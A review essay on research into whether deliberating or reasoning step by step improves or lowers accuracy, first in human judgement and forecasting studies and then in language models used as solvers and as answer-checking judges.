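Explaining a preference can change it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students rate brands of strawberry jam and compared their ratings with those of experts. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who simply tasted the jams. According to Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, a popular account of the study, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams and about 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons.

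In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler argue that people asked for reasons tend to settle on whatever is easy to say, which may not be what matters most. A student might find it easier to comment on how lumpy a jam is than on how it tastes. Expert opinion is a debatable standard of accuracy here, though, because disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't a mistake in the way that miscounting is.

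Forecasts avoid that problem because they can be checked against what happened. In 1999, Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict games in the last-16 round of the American college tournament. Those who analysed their reasons before predicting picked fewer winners than those who didn't. But that round has only eight games a year, and every participant's score depended on the same few results. If some of the games were upsets, a way of thinking that happened to favour underdogs would look more accurate than it is.

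In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown studied a larger set of forecasts, made by 150 people who each predicted the score of all 380 English Premier League football matches in the 2017/18 season and could revise their predictions before kick-off. The revisions made the predictions worse, partly because people changed the expected number of goals by too much. This wasn't an experiment, since people chose when to revise, and nobody had to write down reasons. The finding does fit the basketball result, though. A football score depends heavily on chance, and a forecaster who thinks again may give too much weight to a detail that is only slightly informative.

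### Distraction in place of deliberation

From 2004, the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues argued that people make better complex choices after a few minutes of distraction than after a few minutes of careful thought, because the mind goes on working on the problem unconsciously. In the usual experiment, people read 12 statements about each of four cars, one of which has more good features than the others. One group then thinks about the cars for three minutes while the other does a puzzle, and both groups choose a car. Across six experiments by proponents of the theory, 62% of the distracted people picked the best car, compared with 31% of those who had deliberated.

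That advantage disappeared in a much larger test. Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, ran the experiment with 399 students under the conditions proponents identified as most favourable. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after a word-search puzzle. They picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% of the time after the puzzle, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. These first-choice results were about eight times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has the effect the earlier experiments implied.

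Nieuwenstein and colleagues also pooled 61 published comparisons. Twelve significantly favoured distraction, four significantly favoured deliberation, and 45 found no significant difference. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from small, imprecise studies, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the average to 0.018. Years earlier, Acker's *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making* had also reported little evidence for the theory, based on a replication with 98 students and a meta-analysis of 17 experiments.

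Neither distraction nor deliberation has an advantage in this task. Students who could think for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average, and those who took longer were no more accurate. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suggest that people make up their minds while reading about the options, then use the deliberation time to look for support for that choice.

Even if the original claim had held up, it would have been weak support for answering at once, because the distracted group also waited three minutes before choosing. According to the theory, that wait produced the better choice.

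### Where thinking again helps

In 2020, Bence Bago, David Rand and Gordon Pennycook tested whether deliberation helps people tell true news headlines from false ones. Their 1,635 participants judged each headline twice, first quickly while holding something else in memory, which left little capacity for reasoning, and then with as much time as they wanted. After thinking, people believed fewer of the false headlines, and their belief in the true ones did not fall. For a verifier, this would be a higher true negative rate without a lower true positive rate. The political divide in their answers stayed the same, although some researchers had expected deliberation to make people better at defending whatever suited their politics.

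In 2005, Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller looked for erasure marks on 1,561 multiple-choice exam papers from a psychology course and found 3,291 changed answers. Of these, 51% went from wrong to right and 25% from right to wrong, and nearly all the rest went from one wrong answer to another. Many students nevertheless believe that they should stick with their first answer. The researchers argue that this belief persists because changing a right answer to a wrong one is more painful, and so easier to remember, than failing to change a wrong one.

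The students chose which answers to change, presumably because they had noticed a problem. The result therefore supports acting on a specific doubt. It doesn't show that reconsidering every answer would help, since a student who had no such doubt might change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Exam answers improved with revision, while the football forecasts got worse. This is probably partly because a student can work out an exam answer by rereading the question or remembering a fact, but nobody can work out the score of a match before it is played. Headlines fall in between, because readers can compare them with what they already know but usually can't tell for certain whether they are true.

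### Right answers that come at once

Psychologists often study deliberation with problems that suggest a wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? The right answer is five cents. Ten cents comes to mind easily, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people who spend longer on such problems are more likely to get them right.

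The traditional explanation is that everyone thinks of the wrong answer first and careful people then correct it. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested this with the same two-response method, asking for one answer under pressure and another after free deliberation. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (Byrd, Joseph and colleagues, 2023) reports that 67% of the people whose final answer was correct had already been correct the first time. It also cites another experiment, in which people thought aloud while solving such problems and 77% of the correct responses began with the correct answer.

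The 67% figure is compatible with a large gain from deliberation. If 30 people in 100 end up with the right answer, about 20 of them had it at once and 10 found it by thinking. Provided that nobody switched from right to wrong, deliberation raised the number of correct answers by half.

Some people who answer these tests correctly at once may be drawing on years of practice, since general mathematical ability is often the best predictor of scores on the mathematical versions. Byrd and colleagues used verbal problems instead, to reduce the role of mathematical skill. One asks what place you would be in after passing the runner in second place. The correct answer is second, though it is tempting to say first.

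In their first study, 99 people took a ten-question test, about half of them thinking aloud. Raters then judged whether each answer involved reflection, meaning that the person reconsidered a first response or gave a reason for or against one. About 80% of correct answers involved reflection, as did 28.5% of the tempting wrong answers. The paper gives an example of someone who reconsidered but kept the wrong answer: "I want to say 1st but, umm, yeah, 1st."

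These percentages are approximate because the raters agreed only moderately about what counted as reflection, and someone who says just "second" may have reasoned silently. About 27% of the people who thought aloud said they had seen at least one of the questions before, and they did much better than the rest.

Thinking aloud made no detectable difference to scores, whereas research on faces and grammars found harm. Byrd and colleagues distinguish between saying what is already on one's mind and explaining or justifying it. Speaking thoughts aloud usually leaves performance unchanged, while a request for an explanation can lead people to construct reasons that played no part in their thinking. This distinction likely helps explain the different results, because the experiments that found harm asked for descriptions, rules or reasons, not just a running report of thoughts.

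### What the harmful tasks have in common

Deliberation did the clearest harm when people could perceive more than they could put into words. It is hard to describe a face well enough to tell it from seven similar ones, and most people lack precise words for the taste of jam. Forecasting is easier to put into words, but a good forecast combines many weak clues, and people who list their reasons tend to favour the few that make a good story.

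Liu and colleagues report that verbal overshadowing, the harm from describing something, does not occur with material that is easy to put into words, such as a spoken statement, or when people solve logical problems. In those tasks, words can express all the information needed for the judgement.

Deliberation helped most where people could check their answers. In the bat-and-ball problem, they can add the two prices and compare the total with $1.10. Exam candidates can reread the question, and readers of headlines can ask whether the claim fits what they know. People trying to remember a face have no comparable check, because thinking longer won't show them that they have misremembered the nose.

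Byrd and colleagues note that quick judgement may be good enough in a domain that someone knows well, while an unfamiliar one may require reflection to overcome mistakes. An expert may therefore need almost no deliberation on a problem that a beginner needs to think through.

### Checking a proof, a sum or a program

By these criteria, checking a solution is mostly the kind of task that deliberation helps. The rules of arithmetic and logic are explicit, and a reader can apply them line by line. For example, a program meant to add the whole numbers from 1 to 10 might stop its loop at 9 and return 45 instead of 55. It looks almost identical to the correct program, but anyone who traces the loop and writes down the running total will find the mistake.

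Someone checking a proof also has the solution in front of them, so they can go back to the original line whenever their notes seem doubtful. In the face and grammar experiments, people judged from memory, and what they put into words could interfere with that memory. When checking a proof, writing things down leaves less to remember, which helps because few people can track several changing variables in their heads.

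Experienced checkers rely partly on recognition. A teacher who has marked hundreds of papers may sense that a solution is wrong before finding the error, perhaps because the answer is an odd size or the method is unusual. If asked to justify that impression, the teacher could end up dismissing it. Such impressions help a checker decide where to look, but they depend on how typical a solution is, and an unusual solution can be correct. They are least useful for catching mistakes that look ordinary, such as a loop that stops one step early.

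Applying the rules of arithmetic won't reveal a mistake in the plan, like the one in the duck-egg solution. Finding it still requires reading the problem and reasoning in words, and saying aloud what each number stands for would probably help.

None of these experiments asked people to verify a complete worked solution with and without written reasoning, so the claim that deliberation helps with verification is an inference from similar tasks. Fallshore and Schooler's experiment did ask students for a yes-or-no verdict on whether something followed the rules, but the students, unlike someone checking a sum, had not been told the rules.

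The kind of deliberation matters too. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who explained how inconsistent statements could all be true were afterwards less likely to notice the contradiction. A reader who tries to explain why each step of a proof works could make the same mistake by supplying a justification that the proof lacks.

Explaining can also make people miss exceptions. In other research that Liu and colleagues review, asking people to explain what they saw helped them find broad, simple patterns, but when the patterns had exceptions, those who explained learned more slowly and made more errors. These people were learning categories, so the findings apply only loosely to proofs, but proofs also often fail at exceptions. For example, dividing both sides of an equation by x is familiar and easy to explain, but it is invalid when x is zero. A checker who asks when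 the step would fail is more likely to catch this than one who explains why it usually works.

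## When step-by-step reasoning lowers language models' accuracy

Liu and colleagues apply this psychology to language models. To predict when a chain of thought will lower accuracy, they look for tasks that people do worse when they think in words, then ask whether the same limitation applies to models. A model has to reason in language, as people do when they explain themselves, but it can use far more text at once than a person can remember.

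They turned six such tasks into large problem sets and compared immediate answers with reasoned ones. They expected harm when models judged strings against a hidden grammar, recognised faces, or learned labels that follow a rule with exceptions. They thought it less likely when models spotted contradictions, estimated water levels in tilted cups, or chose among apartments with long lists of features. Two of the models they tested gave these results:

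| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, reasoned | Claude 3 Opus, direct | Claude 3 Opus, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden grammar | 87.5% | 64.4% | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Picking a face from five | 64.0% | 51.2% | 44.0% | 29.6% |
| Labels with exceptions (passes needed) | 2.9 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Contradictions (largest problem set) | 53.2% | 93.9% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Tilted cups | 38% | 40% | 42% | 38% |
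| Apartments (closest choices) | 47% | 45% | 35% | 50% |

### The hidden grammar

The grammar task is the most relevant here because it requires a yes-or-no verdict. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars like the one in Fallshore and Schooler's experiment. In each prompt, they listed 15 legal strings and asked whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the 4,400 test strings did, and the rest were legal strings with one letter changed. They told the model either to answer only "Yes" or "No", with a limit of ten tokens, or to reason first, with a limit of 1,000.

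Reasoning also lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.0% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 65.9% to 57.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, rising from 65.9% to 67.7%. The largest reported drop, on 440 of the problems, was 36.3 percentage points, from 94.0% for GPT-4o without reasoning to 57.7% for o1-preview, which always reasons. GPT-4o got only 62.5% on a set of 440 problems when it reasoned, so the change of model probably explains little of the drop.

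In one printed transcript, GPT-4o wrongly stated that all the example strings have seven letters, then rejected the legal string DGBDQC for having six. Nine of the 15 examples have fewer than seven letters. Every adjacent pair of letters in DGBDQC occurs in the examples, so checking letter pairs would have supported accepting it.

People had to remember the strings, but GPT-4o had all 15 in its prompt and still wrote something false about them. When Liu and colleagues told it to look for letter pairs, its accuracy rose only to 68.4%. Reasoning step by step still lowered its accuracy on simpler grammars, until the grammar was so simple that GPT-4o got every string right with or without reasoning.

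### Where the human effects did and did not appear

In the face task, the models saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. Reasoning lowered accuracy for all six models, though one model's drop was small enough to be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost perfect without reasoning and lost only three points with it. Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o pairs of faces and asked whether they showed the same person. Its accuracy fell from 72% to 62% with reasoning, but this test had only 100 pairs.

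In the labelling task, a model went through a list of ten vehicles repeatedly, guessing which of two classes each belonged to, and was told the right answer after each guess. One feature predicted the class for eight of the ten vehicles, and each vehicle had a unique licence plate. GPT-4o usually got all ten right by the second or third pass when it answered directly. When it reasoned step by step, it still got about eight right after 15 passes, the same score as using the predictive feature alone.

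Reasoning made some models better at detecting contradictions. Explaining away an inconsistency makes people worse at noticing it, but GPT-4o became much better after reasoning, even when the prompt asked for such an explanation. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas models' training data includes a great deal of it. GPT-4o's accuracy without reasoning was also close to chance, so it had a lot of room to improve. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, which were more accurate to begin with, mostly got slightly worse.

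Step-by-step reasoning didn't significantly change any model's accuracy on the tilted-cup task. People do better on it by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words, but models probably lack the bodily sense that verbal reasoning would disrupt. Reasoning usually helped models choose between apartments, because they can reread every feature and add up the advantages. The larger replication described earlier also found that deliberation doesn't make people worse at this kind of choice, so the effect may not exist in people.

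Reasoning therefore lowered accuracy in the three tasks where Liu and colleagues most expected it to. They also compared their 50 results with 100,000 random draws from 378 earlier comparisons of direct and reasoned answers, and no draw showed as large an average loss. That test overstates how certain the rule is, because the 50 results come from only six tasks and a few models and so are far from independent. Later work also suggests that reasoning can affect related tasks differently. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different effects on tests of social and non-social associations.

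### Newer models

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. Researchers can compare the same model with its thinking mode on and off. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on tasks about the characters in a string, such as deciding whether the string is a palindrome (reads the same in both directions).

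With no worked examples in the prompt, thinking raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognizing palindromes from 91.9% to 95.5%. With four examples, thinking lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 88.6%, entirely because the model rejected more real palindromes. It accepted 363 of the 400 palindromes without thinking and 309 with it. It rejected 399 of the 400 other strings without thinking and all 400 with it. The reported statistics imply that only one of the two modes was right on 57 strings, and that the mode without thinking was right on 55 of them.

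Liu and colleagues' rule would not have predicted this, since a palindrome is easy to define in words and to check letter by letter. Larni and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds variation that does more harm than good when a model is already nearly perfect. But thinking helped on the same task when there were no examples, so this can't be the whole explanation. Larni and colleagues also caution that switching modes changes the prompt format and output length as well as the reasoning. In another model, Gemma4-31B, thinking made almost no difference on the four easiest tasks.

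In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to think at length with ordinary models from the same families. Most had between 3 and 9 billion parameters. The thinking models were more accurate on four of six benchmarks. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions about short passages, the ordinary models scored 58.4% and the thinking models 54.1%, a difference of about 15 questions in 350.

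Nyandwi and colleagues had GPT-4o label the behaviours and failures in each response. On LogiQA2, the ordinary models skipped necessary steps more often than the thinking models (in 34.2% of responses, compared with 20.3%), but they were also right more often. Nyandwi and colleagues infer that quickly recognising an argument's form helps on these questions. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the thinking models still reached the right answer in 40.8% of responses with at least one labelled failure, compared with 17.8% for the ordinary models.

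That contrast fits the idea that reasoning helps with computation and can hurt with pattern recognition. But the result is the main evidence that LogiQA2 is a pattern-recognition task, and someone deciding in advance whether to use reasoning might well have grouped logic questions with mathematics.

### Reasoning past the right answer

A model can also reach the right answer and then abandon it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for this by cutting off a model's reasoning after each step and making it answer. If any of these early answers was right but the final one was wrong, they counted the case as harmful overthinking. If the model kept reasoning but stayed right, they called the extra reasoning merely verbose.

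For two language models, they reported the following accuracies:

| Model and benchmark | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, science questions (GPQA) | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, science questions (GPQA) | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

No real system can achieve the last column, because stopping there requires already knowing the right answer. The measure also counts lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen3 wrote about 125 steps on each question, so it had many chances to land on the right option without solving the problem. Luck is a less plausible explanation on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999. Caldarella and colleagues also found more harmful overthinking on open-ended than on multiple-choice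 questions across their image-based benchmarks, the reverse of what guessing alone would produce.

Even so, full reasoning was far more accurate than no reasoning in all four rows. The harm that Caldarella and colleagues measured only reduces a large overall gain, so it is no reason to prefer immediate answers on these problems.

Stopping earlier didn't solve the problem. In the image-based tests, ending the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. The reasoning sometimes ended on a wrong answer that later steps would have corrected.

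### Evidence that reasoning does little harm

Language models usually answer easy questions correctly without reasoning step by step, so reasoning can fix few errors but could introduce many. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested this with 1,327 simple questions from 72 fields. They kept a question only if another model had answered it correctly in all eight attempts. They compared Qwen3 models of five sizes with thinking on and off.

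Thinking raised the smallest model's average accuracy by 3.7 points. The other four models' averages changed by between −0.1 and +0.9 points. The largest loss for any model on any type of question was 1.1 points. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that evidence of significant harm in these models is limited, although thinking made them much slower.

On Aggarwal and colleagues' hard problems, thinking raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 14.0% to 52.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 32.1% to 58.3%. These gains are weak evidence of how often thinking helps in general, because they chose reasoning tasks where a small thinking model beat a large non-thinking one. The easy questions give better evidence about harm, since their selection favoured direct answers.

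Reasoning can also help with questions about language. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On hard questions about the most deeply nested sentences, thinking raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% when the sentence described something plausible, and from 15.6% to 60.8% when it described something implausible. Thinking evidently helped Claude follow a sentence's structure even when its meaning was unlikely.

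Studies commonly find that longer reasoning goes with more errors, but question difficulty could cause both. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* describes accuracy as often rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They sampled many responses to each question from 25 models and paired short responses with ones at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan.

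In the raw data, longer responses from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode were less accurate (correlation −0.252), but the difference almost vanished between paired responses that shared a plan. Across 13 separately trained reasoning models, the longer response was 0.5 points less accurate on MATH-500 (confidence interval from about zero to 1.0 points less accurate). One family of DeepSeek models was 1.9 points more accurate with longer responses.

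Wang and Reid then examined what the extra text contained. Checking, such as substituting an answer back into the problem, distinguished longer responses that succeeded from those that failed, while restating or elaborating a point did not. In a separate experiment, they padded concise reasoning with fluent but irrelevant text, and accuracy stayed close to that of the concise version. They conclude that the content of the tokens matters more than their number.

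These findings are compatible with those of Caldarella and colleagues. Wang and Reid's method compares responses that follow the same plan, so it would tend to exclude a pair in which a short response solves the problem and stops while the other solves it and then switches to a different argument. Wang and Reid show that length by itself does little harm, but they don't show how much harm switching arguments can do.

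### How reasoning could cause errors

One common explanation is that errors build up. If a model gets each step wrong with probability e, and never corrects itself, the chance that all n steps are right is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each step independently had a 1% chance of error, a chain of 100 steps would be entirely correct only 37% of the time. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) attributes errors in mathematics, logic and programming to choosing the wrong one of several plausible next steps.

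The formula is too pessimistic for models that can recover from a mistake, as the thinking models did on MATH-500. It also doesn't imply that answering at once is safer, since a model that skips the written steps still has to get the result somehow. In the cases that Caldarella and colleagues examined, the most common reason for abandoning a right answer was always an error in logic or in reading the image, rather than in calculation. One false claim near the start was enough to cause GPT-4o's mistake on DGBDQC, so that error didn't depend on a long chain.

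Further reasoning can also lead a model to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one. Aggarwal and colleagues give an example in which a model has to name the atmospheric layer that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The model soon mentions the ozone layer, the expected answer. It then reasons about whether the ozone layer is a layer or only part of one, and gives the stratosphere as its final answer.

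Yet reconsidering helps more often than such examples suggest. Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. In thinking mode, responses that corrected an earlier step were 26.7 percentage points more accurate than responses to the same problem that didn't. Responses that expressed doubt were about as accurate as those that didn't. This comparison doesn't prove that self-correction caused the improvement, and GPT-4o was given the right answers when it labelled the responses, which may have biased the labels. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reconsidering usually lowers accuracy.

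Written reasoning may also lower accuracy by bringing in irrelevant considerations. When Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, the Qwen3 models wrote about 42 more thinking tokens for each added option. This shows that irrelevant material lengthens reasoning, but not that it causes errors. Caldarella and colleagues count irrelevant detours as logical errors but don't separate them from contradictions and unsupported conclusions. The evidence for this explanation is therefore mostly examples.

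The remaining explanation, and the one closest to the psychology, is that reasoning in words gives more weight to whatever is easy to say. The vehicle task is the best evidence for it. "Vehicles suited to the cold belong in this class" is easier to write as a reason than ten separate licence plates, and GPT-4o's score settled at the level that rule would produce. When Liu and colleagues explicitly told the models to match the plates, reasoning did as well as answering directly, so the harm came from what the models reasoned about.

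A similar instruction recovered only about four of the 23 points that GPT-4o had lost on the grammar. GPT-4o may have been unable to check letter pairs reliably in writing, or its direct answers may have drawn on more than pairs, but Liu and colleagues' results don't show which.

### From solving to judging

Most of these studies measured how well models solve problems, and several of their "non-thinking" conditions still allowed some written reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues gave both ordinary and thinking models chain-of-thought prompts where the benchmark provided them. Qwen3-14B wrote nearly 1,600 tokens on average on Aggarwal and colleagues' hard problems, even with thinking off. These studies compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning, so they can't show how well a verifier would do with a one-token verdict.

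The tasks involving the hidden grammar, pairs of faces and palindromes are closer to verification because each requires a yes-or-no answer, and the direct condition asked for little or nothing else. They show that reasoning can make yes-or-no verdicts less accurate. The palindrome result also suggests checking whether reasoning lowers a verifier's true positive rate, since a small change in overall accuracy could hide the drop. But a verifier checking a mathematical solution knows the rules, unlike in the grammar task, and may need several steps that depend on one another, unlike in the palindrome task.

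An early correct answer is also weaker evidence of successful reasoning when the task is judging. A model that produces the correct AIME answer halfway through its reasoning has probably solved the problem, since a random guess would almost never be right, whereas a verifier choosing between two verdicts would guess correctly half the time. A verifier that starts with the correct verdict and then switches to the wrong one may therefore have been guessing at first, and counting such reversals as harmful overthinking would exaggerate the harm done by reasoning.

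Reasoning also does not necessarily correct a judgement that starts out wrong. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) examines how Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 32B evaluate sources with thinking on and off. In both modes, the models responded to whether a source sounded methodical but barely distinguished specious numbers from plausible ones. A verifier with the same weakness could write a long critique of a solution containing specious numbers and still accept it, unless it recalculated them.

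## Judging a solution against a known answer

A verifier with a reference answer can compare the solution's final answer to it instead of working through the problem. If direct verdicts work well anywhere, they should work well on this task.

In *VerifyBench* (2025), Yan and colleagues tested four Llama judges with and without reference answers. Removing the reference lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 74.0% for Llama 4 Scout and from 83.3% to 75.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. The smallest judge, with 3 billion parameters, scored 61.0% even with the reference, so comparing answers is not easy for every model.

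*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the comparison into two steps. The judge first finds the final answer, which may be buried in a long solution among intermediate results and abandoned attempts. It then decides whether that answer is equivalent to the reference. Programs that judge by fixed rules often fail on unusual formats, such as "one hundred" for "100". One of them, Math-Verify, correctly judged 86.7% of the mathematics answers in the paper's test set.

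Some comparisons also depend on the question. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a problem that asks for a simplified expression, where an unsimplified answer is wrong even though it equals the reference. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, a solution needs to match only one.

### Small judges with ten tokens or 8,192

*SLMJury* is the largest comparison of direct and reasoned verdicts in which judges have a reference answer. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Two student models, one strong and one weaker, each attempted all 32,412 problems, which gave 64,824 solutions to judge in each setting. Thirteen judges gave both direct verdicts, limited to ten tokens, and reasoned verdicts, limited to 8,192 tokens. The other three always reason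 first, so they gave only reasoned verdicts.

On mathematics, direct verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges. On general reasoning, reasoned verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13. Some of the differences were large:

| Judge and benchmark | Direct | Reasoned | Accepting every solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, all eight | 89.55% | 87.17% | 68% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, all eight | 43.15% | 65.53% | 68% |
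| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM-Plus | 96.01% | 85.50% | 70% |
| Qwen3-4B, WinoGrande | 71.43% | 94.55% | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the students' own accuracy, and it changes how two rows should be interpreted. Reasoning raised LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy by 22 points, but the model still did worse than a program that accepts everything. Qwen3-4B's direct verdicts on WinoGrande were also no better than such a program, so the lack of reasoning was not their only problem.

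Phi-4's direct verdicts had the highest overall accuracy of any judge in either mode. The best of the three models that always reason, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, reached 88.75%.

### What the averages conceal

The overall figures weight each benchmark by its size, and almost a third of the problems come from GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems by, for example, changing their numbers. Reasoning lowered Phi-4's accuracy by 6.7 points on GSM-Plus, but by 0.9 on GSM8K and 0.2 on MATH. GSM-Plus accounts for about nine-tenths of Phi-4's overall loss. Most of the other larger judges also lost more accuracy on GSM-Plus than on the other two mathematics benchmarks, so the advantage of direct verdicts may depend on something particular to its altered problems.

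Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether direct or reasoned verdicts work better depends on the kind of task, not the judge's ability. Yet on mathematics, all seven judges with more than 3 billion parameters did better with direct verdicts, while five of the six with 3 billion or fewer did better with reasoning. Very small judges may be unreliable at comparing two answers directly, which would explain why writing out the comparison helps them.

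General reasoning shows no such division. Reasoning helped Qwen3-14B but hurt Phi-4, a model of about the same size, and Qwen3-8B's two averages differed by only 0.03 points. The count of 8 judges against 5 is therefore weak evidence of how reasoning would affect a new judge.

The explanation for the general tasks is also doubtful. The task in WinoGrande is to decide which of two people or things a sentence refers to, and Laddha and colleagues attribute Qwen3-4B's gain to resolving the reference step by step. But the judge already had the correct option in its prompt and only had to compare it with the student's. Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B did this with about 94% accuracy without step-by-step reasoning. One possible cause of the gain is labelling, since WinoGrande's options are numbered 1 and 2 but the scoring program converts them to A and B. If the prompt showed "1" in one place and "A" in another,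 a judge might have needed to write a few words to match them.

HellaSwag, where the student picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, raises a similar doubt. The strongest judges all scored between 79% and 80% on it in both modes. Laddha and colleagues say the benchmark requires common sense, but again the judges were given the right option. The judges would share a ceiling like this if the program that produced the labels treated as correct had misread some of the students' answers. They say the program may misclassify a small fraction of cases, but it would have to misclassify about a fifth to account for these scores, so this explanation remains a guess. Combining judges did not get past the ceiling, and the best panel of three gained only 0.06 points over Phi-4 alone across the eight benchmarks.

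### Following the student's steps

Laddha and colleagues looked most closely at errors by Qwen2.5-3B, whose accuracy fell by 10.5 points on GSM-Plus and 11.8 on MATH when it reasoned. They report that the errors were concentrated on solutions that were partly right but ended in a wrong answer. The model went through the solution's steps, found them plausible, and accepted the solution even though its final answer didn't match the reference. They call this "reasoning sycophancy".

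The duck-egg solution is the sort of text that could cause it. A judge that writes "16 × 3 = 48, which is correct" and then confirms three more true equations has written four reasons to accept the answer by the time it reaches 82, while a judge that must reply in one word has written none.

Only about 30% of the GSM-Plus solutions were wrong, so if all of Qwen2.5-3B's additional errors there were of this kind, its true negative rate would have fallen by about 35 points. That would make the judge much worse for filtering or training than the drop in accuracy suggests. But Laddha and colleagues do not report how often this pattern occurred, or the true positive and true negative rates for the two modes. A reasoning judge could also reject correct solutions if it solved the problem itself, got a different answer and trusted that answer over the reference.

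An experiment with debate gives some further evidence that plausible text can mislead a judge. Three copies of Qwen3-4B judged the same solution, read one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts. In 35–40% of the cases where they disagreed at first, incorrect arguments led a copy that had been right to change its verdict. The final verdicts were 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.8% for one copy reasoning alone.

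Direct verdicts are not free of the problem. For the three best direct judges, 60–65% of errors were acceptances of wrong answers.

### Strict and lenient instructions

Laddha and colleagues also gave five judges an extra instruction on how to judge. The strict version described a highly critical academic reviewer who penalises missing steps, and the lenient version described a supportive teacher who gives partial credit. Both conflict with the main prompt's instruction to consider only the final answer.

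| Judge | Direct: none / strict / lenient | Reasoned: none / strict / lenient |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86.8% / 86.7% / 76.6% | 83.7% / 78.3% / 81.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.2% / 86.9% / 86.9% | 87.6% / 75.7% / 86.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.6% / 89.0% / 89.7% | 87.8% / 87.7% / 87.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.5% / 89.4% / 89.4% | 87.9% / 87.8% / 88.0% |
| Phi-4 | 89.6% / 89.8% / 89.3% | 87.2% / 87.3% / 85.9% |

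The lenient instruction hurt LLaMA-3.1-8B's direct verdicts most. According to Laddha and colleagues, the judge began accepting wrong answers that came with plausible reasoning. The strict instruction had little effect on any direct verdicts but lowered Phi-4-mini's reasoned accuracy by 12 points, because the judge reasoned its way into rejecting correct answers. A critical judge can find more faults in a long response, including in steps it should have ignored.

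Across the six instructions that Laddha and colleagues tried, the gap between a judge's best and worst accuracy was wider with reasoning for three judges and narrower for two, so reasoning did not in general make judges more sensitive to the choice of instruction.

Small differences between the modes can reverse when the prompt changes, as they did for Qwen3-4B. Its reasoned verdicts were 0.2 points more accurate without an additional instruction, but its direct verdicts were one to two points more accurate with either the strict or the lenient instruction. The wording of the prompt can therefore matter as much as whether the judge reasons.

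### What else changed with the reasoning

Both main prompts told the judge to look only at the final answer and ignore the student's steps. The direct prompt asked for one word, while the other asked for an explanation followed by a boxed verdict. The token limit changed along with the prompt and format. Some of these differences were unavoidable, since a judge has to be told to reason, but the results apply to this particular request for an explanation. A prompt that asked the judge to copy out and compare the two final answers might have kept it from considering the student's steps.

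The five Qwen3 judges also chose tokens differently in the two modes. For direct verdicts, they had thinking off and always chose the likeliest next token. For reasoned verdicts, Laddha and colleagues turned thinking on and sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6, which adds randomness. Sampling can't explain the whole result, because the other eight judges used the likeliest token in both modes and five of them still did better on mathematics with direct verdicts.

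Missing verdicts don't explain this either. Every judge except the two smallest gave a readable verdict more than 99% of the time in both modes.

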